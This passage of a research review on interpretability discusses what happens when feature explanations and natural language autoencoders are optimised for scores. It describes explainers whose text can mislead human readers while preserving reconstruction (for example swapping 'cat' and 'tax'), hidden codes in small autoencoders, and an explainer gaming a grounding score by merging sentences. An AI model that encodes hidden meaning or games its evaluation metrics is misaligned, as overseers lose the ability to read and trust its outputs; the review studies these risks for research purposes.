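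He and colleagues varied the number of candidate explanations per feature from two to six to ten. With more candidates, texts written from the explanations activated the features more often, but the explanations described the features' effect on the model's output less well. The researchers suggest that choosing for high activation narrows an explanation's meaning. The changes were fairly small, and some may be due to chance.

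In one of their examples, an explanation about the programming language Dart led to a text with an activation of 135.54, compared with a maximum of 80.59 among the activations Neuronpedia had stored for that feature. He and colleagues take this as a success. It shows that the explanation identifies something that strongly activates the feature, but not that it covers the ordinary texts in which the feature is active.

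### Text trained to rebuild activations

The clearest cases of a score rising while explanations get worse come from natural language autoencoders, which are trained to describe an activation in text that lets a second model rebuild it. In early runs that skipped initial training on ordinary summaries, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some explainers' output degenerate into garbled text while reconstruction improved.

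Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction requires a text only to identify an activation, not to describe it, much as a library shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that the text can be made misleading to human readers without changing any reconstruction score. For example, the explainer could swap the words "cat" and "tax" throughout its text, and the second model could swap them back before rebuilding the activation.

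Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found such codes in an artificial setting, using small autoencoders trained on templated stories and marketplace scenes where the content of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, reconstruction came to depend on some false wording. When Dingeto substituted a second model that had not trained with the explainer, most of that dependence disappeared, but the dependence on true claims remained.

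The evidence from full-sized models is milder. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their parts or translated them into French, reconstruction got only slightly worse. With the warm start and a penalty on drift, writing quality still declined steadily over training, but the rate of false claims stayed about level and the explanations did better on tests of whether they contained known information. Because models did most of the judging, we don't know how much harder the later explanations would be for a person to understand.

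Dingeto also tried to correct a weakness of the reconstruction score by using a grounding score. A claim counts as grounded if replacing it with a false alternative makes the reconstruction worse. Dingeto selected explanations by a grounding score and, in a separate attempt, trained the explainer on one. Both raised the score, but an independent audit of individual claims found no improvement. The explainer had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units the score counted.

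Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accuracy directly, using Claude to reward true claims and penalise false ones throughout training. The explanations made fewer false claims, but mainly because they became vaguer. For a notice about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary explainer named the wrong universities, while the explainer trained with the accuracy reward mentioned only a "likely university setting". When the team limited the reward to a short final phase, accuracy improved with little added vagueness. Readers might well prefer a vague but true explanation to a specific but false one, but the researchers had a language model rate vagueness and did not ask people.

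As longer training continued to improve reconstruction, Bazzani and Mossing's explanations became less likely to reveal how the model had solved a mathematics problem or when a passage's author had lived. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information that helps reconstruction more displaces these details. Yet the explanations kept getting better at revealing secret words that researchers had trained models to conceal. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, likewise found that further reinforcement learning, on the differences between two models' activations, helped recover such words from models not used in the training.

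### Training the features themselves

Optimisation can also change the features that an explainer has to describe. Researchers chose the sparsity penalty in a standard SAE, for example, partly in the hope that sparse features would be easier to understand. Jin and colleagues show how the penalty can produce absorption.

Suppose an activation contains a general concept with strength 3 and a specific one with strength 4, in directions at right angles. Two separate features add 3 + 4 = 7 to the penalty. A single feature in the combined direction adds only $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ and reconstructs the activation equally well. The penalty therefore favours the combined feature, and the general one stays inactive. C2R counters this with an extra penalty on similar features that share a concept between them. This extra penalty targets the structure of the dictionary and doesn't use an explanation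 score.

An SAE trained directly on a detection score could raise its score by learning more features for single words, which score well even in a network with random weights. People would probably find these features clear, but they would learn less about the network from the dictionary. Developers already select for high scores, though less strongly, when they try many designs and publish the one with the best average score.

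### How far the evidence goes for features

No experiment described here has shown that optimising feature explanations for a score makes them harder for people to understand. Choi and colleagues didn't test their explanations on people, and in the SAEExplainer experiment the trained explainer did well with people. The reasons to expect harm from heavier optimisation come from topic models, natural language autoencoders and the known gaps in the scores. They are good reasons, especially for scores that don't penalise broad or narrow explanations, but they don't show how much optimisation it would take to cause harm.

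A direct test would give people explanations of the same features, taken from several stages of training, and ask them to predict activations on new texts, including texts that activate a feature only weakly and similar texts that don't activate it.
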